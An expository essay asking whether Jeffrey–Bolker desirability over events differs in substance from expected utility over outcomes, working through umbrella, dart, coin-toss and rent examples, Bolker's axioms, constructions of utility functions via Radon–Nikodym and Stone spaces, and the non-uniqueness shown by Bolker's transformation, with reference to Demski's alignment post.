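# Utility over outcomes or desirability over events: is the difference one of substance or of notation?

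## The two frameworks and what it would mean for them to be the same

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a company, a computer program) chooses, or ought to choose, when it does not know what will happen. The standard version, expected-utility theory, begins with outcomes. An outcome, or world, is a description that specifies everything the agent cares about. A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome. The value of anything less definite, such as a plan or a bet, is the average of the utilities of the outcomes it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

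Jeffrey–Bolker theory, developed in the 1960s by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, assigns numbers directly to events. An event (here the same as what philosophers call a proposition) is something that may be true or false of the world, such as "it rains". The number assigned to an event is its desirability, written V. Assigning it doesn't require describing a complete world.

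Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, prefer the second theory for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Sceptics think the two theories differ only in notation. A small decision problem, worked out in full, shows what the two groups disagree about.

### One decision, worked twice

A walker must decide whether to take an umbrella. The case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, but the numbers are made up.

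| | No rain (probability 0.7) | Rain (probability 0.3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the umbrella | very comfortable stroll, u = 10 | miserable wet stroll, u = 0 |
| Take the umbrella | comfortable stroll, u = 6 | comfortable stroll, u = 6 |

Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has a utility of 6 whatever the weather, so the walker leaves it. If the chance of rain were above 40%, the walker would take it.

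To evaluate the same decision using events, the walker needs a probability for each combination of weather and choice, so she also needs a probability for her own choice. Suppose she gives 0.4 to taking the umbrella and thinks her choice is independent of the weather.

| Event | P | V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She takes it and it rains | 0.12 | 6 |
| She takes it and it stays dry | 0.28 | 6 |
| She leaves it and it rains | 0.18 | 0 |
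| She leaves it and it stays dry | 0.42 | 10 |

One rule, averaging, gives the value of every broader event. If A and B are incompatible (they cannot both be true), then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

So the value of "A or B" is the average of the two values, weighted by probability. "She leaves the umbrella" can be true in two incompatible ways, wet and dry, so its value is (0.18 × 0 + 0.42 × 10) / 0.60 = 7. The value of "She takes it" is 6. These are the same numbers the first method gave, and the 0.4 has cancelled out. Bradley (2015) explains in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* that Jeffrey's formula reduces to the standard one whenever the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the act and the value of a consequence does not depend on the state in which it occurs.

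The second method also assigns values to events that the first does not. "It rains" has the value (0.12 × 6 + 0.18 × 0) / 0.30 = 2.4, and "it stays dry" has 8.4. These values measure how welcome each piece of news would be. They do depend on the 0.4 probability that the walker has her umbrella, since she would mind the rain much less if she were nearly sure to have it.

The tables also differ, more subtly, in what the 0 represents. The first table treats a miserable wet stroll as a final outcome. In the second, the 0 may itself be an average, because the walker might or might not catch cold. If catching cold has a probability of 0.06 and a value of −4, and escaping it has a probability of 0.12 and a value of 2, the average is again 0. Splitting an event into more specific events that the agent had not distinguished before is called a refinement. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected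 Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, makes the point with a refreshing swim with friends, which the statistician Leonard Savage had offered as an example of an outcome. The swimmer might get cramp, and with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim already depends on beliefs about how likely those things are.

### What each theory takes as given

Expected-utility theory has two classic versions, one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and the other by Savage. Both versions, and the theory of desirability over events, start from an agent's preferences and use a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by probabilities and values.

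| | Takes as given | Ranks | Derives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern (1947) | outcomes and stated chances | lotteries, meaning every way of attaching chances to outcomes | u |
| Savage (1954) | states of the world and outcomes | acts, meaning every way of attaching an outcome to each state | P over states, and u |
| Jeffrey–Bolker (1965–1967) | an algebra of events | every event the agent thinks possible | P and V over the same events |

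Lotteries and Savage's acts are both gambles, meaning rules that assign outcomes to stated chances or to states, whether or not the agent thinks the arrangement possible. Savage's theorem requires the agent to rank all such rules, including those the agent thinks impossible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one of these rules yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which no policy about umbrellas does.

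An algebra of events is a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". If "it rains" and "she takes the umbrella" belong to it, so does "it rains and she does not take the umbrella". The walker's choice belongs to the same collection as the weather, and nobody has to sort events permanently into states and outcomes. Bradley points out that this sorting depends on who is making the decision, since rain is a state of the world for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs a rain dance.

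When two events are combined by "or", each keeps the probability that the agent already gives it. A gamble instead stipulates a chance or a state for each outcome, and according to Broome, Jeffrey thought that avoiding this was his theory's main advantage. But the theory then determines probability and desirability less fully. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes u completely once a zero and a unit are chosen, and Savage's fixes the probabilities as well. Under Bolker's theorem, one ranking of events may fit several pairs of P and V.

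### What Bolker's axioms require

Bolker's theorem has four axioms about preference. *Ordering* requires that the agent can compare any two possible events, and that if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

The *averaging* axiom expresses the formula without numbers. When A and B are incompatible, "A or B" ranks between them, or level with both if they are equally good. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) gives the example of two museums in Los Angeles. Somebody who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty should rank "one or the other" between them. Averaging is much weaker than the corresponding axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, independence, which requires that mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, whatever its probability, leave their order unchanged. Averaging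 also excludes events of probability zero from the ranking, because adding such an event to A could not change A's value, but the axiom requires that adding a worse event lower it.

*Impartiality* is the axiom used to recover probabilities from preferences. In the umbrella table, "takes it, rain" and "takes it, dry" both have the value 6. Joining each by "or" to "leaves it, dry", which has the value 10, gives about 9.1 for the first combination and 8.4 for the second. The less probable the event, the closer the combination's value is to 10, so the difference shows that the two probabilities are unequal. A tie would have shown that they were equal. Impartiality requires that if two equally good events tie when joined to one better or worse event, they tie when joined to any other event incompatible with both.

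That is hardly self-evident, and the explanation uses the formula that the theorem is meant to establish. Jeffrey admitted this in 1965: "The axiom is there because we need it". Broome also finds it unsatisfactory, but adds that one of Savage's postulates is in exactly the same position. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision Symposium in honor of Richard Jeffrey*, went further and called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". If he is right, the theory relies on gambles more than its admirers suggest.

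*Continuity* rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. If a sequence of ever wider (or ever narrower) events closes in on A, and A ranks strictly between B and C, then from some point on the events in the sequence also rank between B and C.

The theorem also requires the algebra to be complete and atomless. Completeness allows "or" to join infinitely many events. In an atomless algebra, every possible event splits into more specific possible events, so no event is a complete world and none could serve as an outcome. The usual defence of atomlessness is that any event, however detailed, can be split further by how some coin would land if somebody tossed it.

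The theory can also be set up without starting from preferences. A commenter on the essay by Herrmann and colleagues pointed out that the ordinary probability axioms and the averaging formula already define the theory's numbers, without a representation theorem. That may be all the theory an agent's designer needs, because the designer can specify the numbers directly instead of inferring them from behaviour.

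### From Jeffrey to AI alignment

Jeffrey published the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Bolker supplied the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966), whose title describes desirabilities, since each is one additive quantity (value times probability) divided by another (probability). Bolker's *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967) then related Jeffrey's model to the classical ones. Economists largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, perhaps because preferences don't determine its probabilities uniquely, and it was mainly philosophers who kept working on it.

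It entered discussions of AI alignment with Demski's (2020) blog post *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, which argues against a view Demski calls "reductive utility". On this view, an agent has beliefs about, more or less, the possible physical configurations of the universe, and its preferences are a function from those configurations to numbers. The function is also computable, so a program given a full description of a world could calculate that world's utility to any desired accuracy. Demski suspected that many people in the field assumed all this without having defended it.

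Demski's counterproposal begins with the agent. Beliefs concern whatever the agent can think about, including tables and chairs as well as quarks. Values attach to events and have to cohere when an event splits into parts, but they don't derive from the values of worlds, and there need not be any worlds. The agent must be able to evaluate events and update those evaluations as it learns. Demski presents this as a conservative position, well within orthodox Bayesian thinking, and credits most of it to Jeffrey, though he does not think Jeffrey was committed to atomlessness. His own preferred version rests on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that one has not yet proved or refuted, and uses Bolker's axioms mainly as a sketch.

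In a later comment, he wrote that he had wanted to make three separate points: that beliefs can attach directly to events, that utilities can too, and that an uncomputable utility function looks less strange when thought of as a coherent set of expectations about events. He called combining them against a single opposing view a false dichotomy for the sake of illustration.

### The sceptic's reply

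Suppose all of Demski's agents exist and behave exactly as he describes. The sceptic answers that they are expected-utility maximizers anyway.

For any utility function and any probabilities over outcomes, let V(A) be the expected utility given that A is true. Then V(A)P(A) is the sum of utility times probability over the outcomes in A. For incompatible A and B, those sums add, and dividing by P(A) + P(B) gives the averaging formula. So every expected-utility maximizer already has Jeffrey–Bolker desirabilities.

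We can also go the other way by treating the four events in the umbrella table as outcomes with utilities 6, 6, 0 and 10. Ordinary expected utility then matches V for all fifteen possible events built from these four, including "it rains". If catching cold turns out to matter, we can split the outcomes and repeat the process. In an atomless algebra the splitting never ends, so the general case needs a proof, but a suitable u exists there too.

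Defenders of desirability over events have conceded much of this. Bolker's canonical example of an averaging preference is the one given by the expected value of a function under a probability measure. Broome argues that a swim is not a proper outcome, but allows that complete possible worlds are plausible candidates. Even Demski, in restating the theory, refers to an underlying function on worlds that would justify the values of events.

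The fact that an AI is part of its world and reasons about its own actions doesn't obviously separate the frameworks either. Savage let consequences be "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned", and that can include the agent's own choices, its source code or its later beliefs. A commenter replying to Herrmann and colleagues argued that Savage's theory can represent the self-referential events it supposedly leaves out if we stretch what counts as a state, an action and a consequence. On this view, choosing between the frameworks would be like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because no observation of an AI could favour one over the other, and engineers could build nothing with one that they couldn't build with the other.

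### Three senses of "the same"

Much of that reply is correct. But "one can redescribe the agent" may mean at least three things, and an argument for one does not automatically support the others.

Two descriptions are *equivalent in ranking* when they order a given set of events in the same way. The umbrella example establishes this kind of equivalence, because all fifteen events get the same numbers, and so the same order, whether one starts from u or from V.

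They are *equivalent in choice* when they predict the same choice in every decision problem, including new kinds. This is a stronger condition than equivalence in ranking. Suppose an observer knows only how the walker ranks her fifteen events, and finds two pairs of probabilities and values that both fit, so the pairs are equivalent in ranking. If somebody then offers her a prize that depends on the weather, a kind of option that was not among the fifteen, the pairs may give different predictions about whether she will take it, because they assign different probabilities to rain. The comparison also has to hold the decision rule fixed. Herrmann and colleagues separate a framework, which represents beliefs and values, from a rule for picking an action, and the Jeffrey–Bolker framework can be used with several rules. Two agents with identical desirabilities and different rules may well act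 differently, but that difference would not show whether values belong on outcomes or on events.

Finally, descriptions are *equivalent in computation* when the same feasible procedures can evaluate them. Suppose that a hundred yes-or-no questions settle everything an agent cares about. There are then about 10^30 outcomes, and a program that values "it rains" by listing them all will not finish. A program that stores a value for "it rains" and adjusts it when the forecast changes doesn't need the list. Both methods may give the same values, but only the second is feasible to run. Demski's case of a button that one can put off pressing forever is more extreme, because the values of the relevant events are easy to calculate but no program can calculate u for every world.

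Which sense matters depends on the claim about AI. Someone summarizing the preferences a system has already shown may need only the first. Someone forecasting what the system will do when given an unfamiliar kind of option needs the second, and an engineer deciding what to store in the system's memory needs the third. The sceptic who makes the Celsius comparison assumes that the frameworks are the same in all three senses.

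## Constructing a utility function from desirabilities

Equivalence in ranking is the easiest of the three senses to settle, because it is a mathematical question. The question is whether, for any agent with probabilities P and desirabilities V, there is a utility function u on complete worlds such that the value of every event is the expected utility given that event. Such a function exists for every agent that satisfies Bolker's axioms. It does not always exist for agents that satisfy averaging but not his other conditions, and Demski's version of the theory allows some of these agents.

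### From utilities to desirabilities

The sceptic has already argued for one direction, that the expected utility given that A is true, written E[u | A], obeys the averaging formula. With infinitely many worlds, an integral replaces the sum of utility times probability, and the argument still works if A has positive probability and u has a finite expectation.

The second proviso excludes the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and the prize is 2^n units of utility after n tails. Every possible length of the game adds 1/2 to the expectation, so the expectation is infinite. Broome points out that the averaging axiom rules out infinite values anyway. Under that axiom, adding a worse event to an infinitely good one would have to lower its value, but the value would still be infinite.

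Desirabilities that come from a utility function also satisfy Bolker's other axioms. Ordering is immediate. Impartiality holds because if two equally desirable, disjoint events still tie when each is joined to a disjoint third event of different desirability, they must be equally probable, and so they tie when joined to any other event disjoint from both. Continuity holds because, as a sequence of events converges to A, their probabilities and total utilities approach those of A. So if the algebra is complete and atomless, an expected-utility maximizer with finite expectations satisfies all of Bolker's axioms.

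### Finitely many events

For the converse, begin with an agent that distinguishes only finitely many events. It cannot go on splitting them forever. At some point it reaches events with no more specific possible events inside them, and these serve as its worlds. The umbrella table had four. Every other event is an "or" of worlds, so let u(w) = V(w) for each world w and apply the averaging formula repeatedly. The result is

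P(A)V(A) = the sum of P(w)u(w) over the worlds w in A,

and dividing by P(A) gives V(A) = E[u | A]. The construction involves no choices, since P and V together fix u completely.

This argument starts from numbers. Somebody who starts from a ranking has to find P and V first, and averaging alone does not guarantee that they exist. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, a paper for the 1998 symposium in Jeffrey's honour, explains what averaging does guarantee. He considers the quantity

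jeffrey(x, A) = xP(A) − P(A)V(A).

The function above can be read as the agent's expected gain from an arrangement that, if A is true, replaces whatever A would have brought with a prize worth x. For a fixed x, the gain for a disjunction of incompatible events is the sum of their separate gains. For a fixed A, the gain increases with x and is zero exactly when x equals V(A). Bolker proved in 1966 that every averaging ranking, given some continuity, comes from a function with these two properties. But such a function need not have the form above, and some averaging rankings cannot be derived from any probabilities and utilities.

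For example, suppose that A, B1, B2, C and D are five incompatible events with scores of 0, −1, 1, 3 and 6. A has weight 8 and the others each have weight 1. The agent values any combination of them at the number x for which the weighted cubes of (x − score) sum to zero. Without the cubes, x would be the ordinary weighted average. The axiom of averaging holds because the sum for two events combined is negative at the value of the worse event and positive at the value of the better one, so it reaches zero between them.

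| Joined by "or" to | Value of the combination with A | Value of the combination with "B1 or B2" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 2 | about 2.46 |

A and "B1 or B2" are equally good. They remain equally good when each is joined to C but not when each is joined to D, which violates impartiality. Every combination of probabilities and utilities produces an impartial ranking, so none can produce this one, however finely we divide the outcomes.

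This agent's ranking therefore cannot be redescribed because it is not impartial. Bolker proves that a ranking is impartial exactly when all the functions jeffrey(x, ·) are combinations of two measures, one of which can serve as probability and the other as probability times value. In his slides for *The Logic of Decision* symposium, he likened the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate and asked how much decision theory one could do with a weaker axiom. The sceptic's claim about "any such agent" is too broad if it includes agents of this kind. It does hold for agents whose designers give them a P and a V that obey the averaging formula, at least when the number of events is finite.

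Even when the algebra is finite, going from a ranking to numbers takes extra assumptions. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, report that Domotor and, later, Gravel, Marchant and Sen proved versions of Bolker's theorem for finite algebras. These versions use axioms similar to Bolker's, plus further conditions on the ranking.

### Bolker's atomless case

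Since no event in an atomless algebra can serve as a world, the construction has to bring in the worlds from outside.

A dart lands somewhere on a line from 0 to 1, with every position equally likely, and an agent wants it to land as far to the right as possible. The event "it lands between a and b" has the value (a + b)/2. "It lands at exactly 0.3" has probability zero, so it is not among the events the agent ranks. But the values of ever narrower intervals around 0.3 approach 0.3, and averaging the function u(x) = x over any event the agent ranks gives that event's value. The points on the line therefore act as worlds, even though none of them is an event the agent ranks.

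The example also shows how an algebra can be both complete and atomless, two requirements that Mongin and Baccelli describe as in tension. The obvious way to make an algebra complete is to include every subset of some set, but then each single point is an event that can't be split. Counting two sets as the same event if they differ only by a set of probability zero solves this, because a single point then counts as the same event as the empty set.

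The general proof has three steps, and it starts from the P and V that Bolker's theorem supplies.

The first step is to check that P is countably additive, meaning that when infinitely many incompatible events are joined by "or", the probability of the result is the sum of their probabilities. Continuity ensures this. Suppose a sequence of events shrinks until nothing is left, while their probabilities stay above some positive number. If each is joined by "or" to another event A, the combinations shrink to A, but the leftover probability keeps their values away from V(A), except perhaps when V(A) is one particular number. If we choose an A with a different value, the values of the combinations do not approach V(A), which contradicts continuity.

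The second step represents events as sets of points. Fremlin (2011), in *Measure algebras*, proves that any algebra with a probability of this kind has the same structure as the measurable sets of some space (the sets that have a probability), ignoring differences of probability zero. The algebra is atomless exactly when the probability on that space is atomless.

Mongin and Baccelli go further and claim that every complete atomless algebra is, up to relabelling, the algebra of measurable subsets of the interval from 0 to 1. This is true only under two conditions that they don't state. One is that the algebra has to carry a countably additive probability that gives every possible event more than zero. For example, if we take the Borel subsets of the line and ignore differences that are topologically small (meagre sets) instead of differences of probability zero, we get a complete atomless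 algebra that has no such probability.

The other condition is separability, which means that countably many events generate all the rest. Fremlin's *Contents of Measure Theory* lists the relevant classification, which distinguishes homogeneous algebras by the number of events needed to generate them. An algebra of events about uncountably many coin tosses can satisfy all of Bolker's conditions but is too large to match the interval. Neither omission harms the sceptic's case, because Bolker's theorem provides the probability and the last step of the proof works on any probability space, separable or not.

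That last step produces u. Let Q(A) = P(A)V(A). Multiplying the averaging formula by P(A or B) gives Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B), so Q is a signed measure, which is additive like probability but can be negative. Also, Q(A) = 0 whenever P(A) = 0. Under these conditions, the Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees a function u on the points of the space whose integral over any event A, with respect to P, is Q(A). Dividing by P(A) gives V(A) = E[u | A].

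We construct u by dividing the whole space at each threshold x into an upper event, whose possible parts are all worth at least x, and a lower event, whose possible parts are all worth at most x. In the dart example, the threshold 0.3 divides the line at 0.3. Raising the threshold shrinks the upper event, and u(w) is the highest threshold at which the point w still belongs to it. The division comes from Bolker's jeffrey function, which is never positive for parts of the upper event and never negative for parts of the lower one.

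Bolker himself calls u the Radon–Nikodym derivative of value (his name for Q) with respect to probability, and remarks that "it too is known when they are". He is discussing rankings that come from a utility function, but his theorem shows that every ranking satisfying his axioms comes from one.

The theorem gives the sceptic a utility function, but it doesn't give single worlds a definite utility. If u(0.3) were a million instead of 0.3, every event about the dart would have the same desirability as before. Only the averages of u over events of positive probability are meaningful, and those averages are the desirabilities. The function also depends on the choice of P and V, and other choices may represent the same ranking.

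### Do worlds have to be ultrafilters?

In the comments on Demski's essay, a commenter defending utility functions called them "possibly equivalent or more general". Demski replied that they are definitely not more general, because anyone with a probability distribution and a utility function can get desirabilities by taking expected values. He had heard that a conversion in the other direction exists and requires ultrafilters, which would make it very non-constructive, but he had not been able to find it.

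An ultrafilter is a natural way to build a world out of events. For every event in the algebra, it selects either the event or its negation, and any finitely many of the events it selects can all be true together. If the events concern coin tosses, and each concerns only finitely many tosses, an ultrafilter amounts to an infinite sequence of heads and tails.

Under Bolker's axioms, the conversion doesn't need worlds. The upper events, one for each threshold, already contain all the information in u. Another commenter suggested a utility function that maps sets of numbers to events, so that the set "between 2 and 3" maps to the event "utility is between 2 and 3". The thresholds define such a function without using worlds. A reader who also wants points can get them from Fremlin's representation, and in the dart example they are positions on a line.

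Ultrafilters become useful once countable additivity is dropped. Demski wanted to drop it, arguing that an agent cannot enforce it by working with only finitely many of its beliefs. He described the Jeffrey–Bolker framework as not requiring it. The averaging formula doesn't, but Bolker's continuity axiom does, so Demski's version is more general than Bolker's. The Radon–Nikodym theorem does not apply directly to Demski's version, because it concerns countably additive measures.

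We can restore countable additivity by moving to the Stone space of the algebra, which is the set of all its ultrafilters. Each event A corresponds to the set of ultrafilters that contain A. If infinitely many events A1, A2 and so on together cover A in this space, then finitely many of them already cover it. Otherwise every finite selection from "A", "not A1", "not A2" and so on would be consistent, so some ultrafilter would contain them all, and it would lie in A but in none of the events that supposedly cover A. (The same argument shows that the space is compact.) An event therefore never divides into infinitely many non-empty events here, so countable additivity holds trivially for the sets that correspond to events. Cardona, Mejía and Uribe-Zapata (2025), in *Finitely Additive Measures on Boolean Algebras*, use this fact to extend a finitely additive measure to a countably additive one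 on the Stone space.

Suppose that V is bounded, so that every desirability lies between −M and M for some number M. Then Q(A) lies between −M·P(A) and M·P(A). The sum Q + M·P is therefore never negative, and it extends to the Stone space in the same way as P. Subtracting the extension of M·P gives an extension of Q that is zero on every set of probability zero. The Radon–Nikodym theorem then gives a function u, also between −M and M, with V(A) = E[u | A] for every event the agent started with.

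The conversion that Demski had heard of therefore exists for bounded desirabilities, and how constructive it is depends on the algebra. For an arbitrary algebra, proving that there are enough ultrafilters requires a weak form of the axiom of choice. If the events can be listed, as the sentences of a language can, one can build an ultrafilter by going down the list and accepting each event that is consistent with everything accepted so far. This does not guarantee that a program could carry out the procedure or calculate u.

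Some of the worlds this construction produces are strange. Suppose an agent faces the button that somebody can put off pressing forever. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "somebody presses it eventually" but zero to a first press on any particular day, and values pressing at 10 and never pressing at 0. Finite additivity permits these beliefs, but no countably additive probability on ordinary histories matches them, because the zeros for the separate days would add up to zero for "eventually". The Stone space has one more point, an ultrafilter that contains "eventually" along with "not on day n" for every n. Such an ultrafilter exists because any finite number of these events are compatible. It receives a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 10. The agent maximizes expected utility, as the sceptic said it would, but over a set of worlds that includes one where somebody presses the button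 but not on any day.

The commenter who proposed treating utility as a function from numbers to events also suggested a simpler way of finding worlds. One could form the algebra's completion by adding every infinite "or" that it lacks, then define worlds as the smallest events in the completion, excluding the impossible event. This doesn't work for atomless algebras, because every possible event in the completion contains a possible event of the original algebra, which splits into two smaller ones. The completion therefore has no smallest possible events either. With coin tosses, for example, the infinite "and" of "the first toss is tails", "the second toss is tails" and so on is the impossible event in the completion rather than a world, because no possible event about finitely many tosses implies all of those statements.

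The completion is also unsuitable for defining probabilities. Completing the algebra of coin tosses produces, up to relabelling, the algebra of subsets of the line with meagre differences ignored, on which no suitable countably additive probability exists. Demski's example, where worlds are infinite strings of bits, works because the strings are the points of the Stone space, though the commenter thought that Demski had implicitly used this definition.

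### Expectations with no utility function behind them

The Stone-space argument assumed that V is bounded. Without that assumption it can fail, and a coin is enough to show how.

Suppose that an agent considers only events that concern finitely many tosses of a fair coin. It assigns the value 2^n to "the first n tosses are all tails", and 0 to any event that rules out an endless run of tails, such as "the third toss is heads". Averaging then gives every event A that allows an endless run of tails the value 1/P(A). For example, "the first two tosses match" has probability 1/2, so its value is 2.

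These values obey the averaging formula because Q(A) = P(A)V(A) is additive. Q(A) equals 1 if A allows endless tails and 0 if it doesn't, and two incompatible events cannot both allow endless tails. For example, "the first toss is tails" has the value 2, the average of two equally likely cases, "tails, tails", worth 4, and "tails, heads", worth 0.

Suppose some u on infinite sequences had these values as its expectations. Every event within the group of sequences that begin with heads has the value 0, so u must be 0 throughout that group, apart from a set of probability zero. The same holds for sequences that begin with one tail and then heads, with two tails and then heads, and so on. Together these groups include every sequence except endless tails, which has probability zero. The expectation of u would therefore be 0. But the certain event has the value 1, so no such u exists.

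Assigning an enormous utility to endless tails does not help, since any number multiplied by a probability of zero is zero. Moving to the Stone space does not help either. Its points in this case are the infinite sequences themselves, and Q extends to a measure that assigns its whole unit of value to endless tails, to which P assigns probability zero. This violates the condition of the Radon–Nikodym theorem.

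Unbounded values alone do not cause the problem. Suppose a second agent's utility is the number of tails before the first head. This agent has a utility function, yet its expected utility after n tails is n + 1, which also grows without limit.

| Tosses so far | Probability | V, doubling agent | P × V | V, counting agent | P × V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
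| 1 tail | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 tails | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 tails | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 11 | about 0.011 |
| n tails | 1/2^n | 2^n | 1 | n + 1 | (n + 1)/2^n |

The difference comes from the products. As the runs of tails become less probable, they contribute less and less to the counting agent's total expectation, but they still contribute all of the doubling agent's.

Let X_n be the value of the event that describes the first n tosses, which is a random quantity before the coin lands. Averaging implies that the expected value of X_(n+1), given the first n tosses, is X_n. Probability theory calls a sequence with this property a martingale. The agent's estimate may change as evidence comes in, but the agent never expects it to rise or fall on average.

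A martingale is uniformly integrable if, for any positive tolerance, there is a cap K such that at every stage n, values of X_n with absolute value above K contribute less than the tolerance to the average of |X_n|. By a standard theorem, X_n is the expectation of some final quantity u, given the first n tosses, exactly when the martingale is uniformly integrable, and u is then the limit of X_n as the tosses continue. The counting agent satisfies this condition, but the doubling agent does not, because for any K, once 2^n exceeds K, the entire expectation of 1 comes from values above K.

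For algebras without a sequence of tosses, the equivalent condition is that P(A)V(A) tends to zero, over all events A, as P(A) tends to zero. This always holds if V is bounded, which is why the Stone-space argument worked.

The doubling agent violates two of Bolker's assumptions, completeness and continuity. Its algebra is atomless, because the next toss can always split an event further, and ordering, averaging and impartiality hold. Completeness fails because "the first head comes on an even-numbered toss" would join infinitely many events about particular tosses, and the algebra contains no narrowest event that includes them all. Continuity fails because of the events "there is a head among the first n tosses", which grow wider with n. The only event in the algebra that includes them all is the certain one. The certain event is worth 1, so it ranks strictly between "the first two tosses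 are heads", worth 0, and "the first toss is tails", worth 2. Continuity requires the widening events to rank strictly between those two as well once n is large enough, but each of them is worth 0.

Demski's conditions, as he stated them, don't exclude this agent. It can calculate every value it uses, and checking any finite number of those values would reveal no mistake. Its expectation is 1 before the first toss, doubles with each tail, and drops permanently to 0 at the first head. With probability 1 a head eventually comes up, so the agent expects value until then but almost surely never gets any. Its expectation resembles the price of a share that will never pay a dividend and that people buy only in the hope of selling it for more. Demski was prepared to accept something similar. He imagined a market in which traders buy and sell shares in utility, and wrote that the shares would settle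 at a price even if they never paid out, "like collector's items".

The sceptic still has a reply, because equivalence in ranking concerns only the order of events. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the coin will land tails forever and a 1/2 chance that it is an ordinary fair coin, and assigns utility 2 to endless tails and 0 to every other sequence. An event A that is compatible with endless tails then has the value 2/(1 + P(A)), where P(A) is its probability for a fair coin, and every other event has the value 0. The doubling agent's values were 1/P(A) and 0. Both formulas rise as P(A) falls, so this person, an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, ranks all events about finitely many tosses in the same order as the doubling agent.

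A similar change of probabilities works whenever desirabilities are bounded above or below. As Broome notes, such values can always be transformed into ones bounded in both directions, and the Stone-space argument then supplies a u. The method is not available if desirabilities are unbounded both above and below. Where it is available, the sceptic gets a utility function by changing what the agent believes. The doubling agent is certain that a head will come up eventually, while its replacement thinks there is an even chance that none ever will.

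## One ranking of events, several utility functions

Someone who knew only how the doubling agent ranks events could not tell it apart from its replacement. Likewise, every ranking that satisfies Bolker's axioms has a utility function, but the ranking doesn't determine which one unless its desirabilities are unbounded both above and below.

### Bolker's transformation

Suppose that P and V represent a ranking. Choose four numbers a, b, c and d, and define

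V'(A) = (aV(A) + b) / (cV(A) + d)

P'(A) = P(A) × (cV(A) + d).

The numbers a, b, c and d must meet three conditions. The factor cV(A) + d must be positive for every event A, so that the new probabilities are positive. It must equal 1 for the certain event, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Finally, ad − bc must be positive.

P' and V' then represent the same ranking. Multiplying out the definitions gives P' = cPV + dP and P'V' = aPV + bP. P and PV are additive, so P' and P'V' are too, and V' therefore satisfies averaging. V' also ranks events in the same order as V, because the slope of (av + b)/(cv + d) in v is (ad − bc)/(cv + d)², which is positive.

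Bolker's theorem also establishes that no other pairs represent the ranking, provided the algebra is complete and atomless. Mongin and Baccelli state this half of the theorem with the certain event assigned 0 in both descriptions, so b = 0 and d = 1. The versions for finite algebras have no such result, and even more pairs may represent the ranking there.

When c = 0, the probabilities don't change and V' = aV + b, which changes only the unit and the zero of the value scale, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any other value of c changes the probabilities, and so changes what the agent believes.

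### Two tenants with one ranking

A tenant is waiting for a letter about her rent. It may stay the same, fall or rise, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and values 0, 1 and −1. Call somebody with these attitudes the neutral tenant. Taking a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1 gives another set of attitudes, which belong to the cautious tenant. (To meet Bolker's conditions, suppose that further events that neither tenant cares about, such as coin tosses, split each of the three without end.)

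| Event | P, neutral | V, neutral | P', cautious | V', cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rent falls | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| It falls or stays the same | 3/4 | 1/3 | 7/8 | 2/7 |
| It stays the same | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| It falls or rises | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It stays the same or rises | 3/4 | −1/3 | 5/8 | −2/5 |
| The rent rises | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

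The two tenants agree on the whole ranking, including the three-way tie in the middle. But the neutral tenant thinks a fall and a rise are equally likely, and minds a rise as much as she would welcome a fall. The cautious tenant thinks a fall is three times as likely as a rise, and minds a rise three times as much as she would welcome a fall.

Now the landlord offers to decide the rent by tossing a fair coin. The rent will fall if the coin lands heads and rise if it lands tails. The offer is worth 0 to the neutral tenant, so she is indifferent between the toss and an unchanged rent. It is worth (2/3 − 2)/2 = −2/3 to the cautious tenant, so she prefers an unchanged rent. If the coin is weighted to land heads 60% of the time, the offer is worth 0.2 to the neutral tenant, who now prefers the toss, and −0.4 to the cautious tenant, who still prefers an unchanged rent.

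The cautious tenant accepts only if the chance of a fall is at least 75%. In this example the threshold is (1 + c)/2, and c can be anything between −1 and 1, so the ranking of events is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 1. An observer who knows only the ranking can infer nothing about which coins the tenant would accept.

Adding the coin toss to the algebra as one more event would not by itself make the tenants' rankings differ. Suppose the neutral tenant already thinks the landlord may toss a coin, and that a fall and a rise in rent would then be equally likely. The transformation applies to these events too, so the cautious tenant thinks that, if the landlord tosses, a fall is three times as likely as a rise. Because of these odds, she ranks the toss level with an unchanged rent, as the neutral tenant does. The tenants rank an offer differently only when it comes with stated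 chances that both believe.

The two tenants also react in the same way to any news that is an event in the algebra. When an agent learns that E is true, the value of A becomes the value of "A and E", which already had a place in the ranking.

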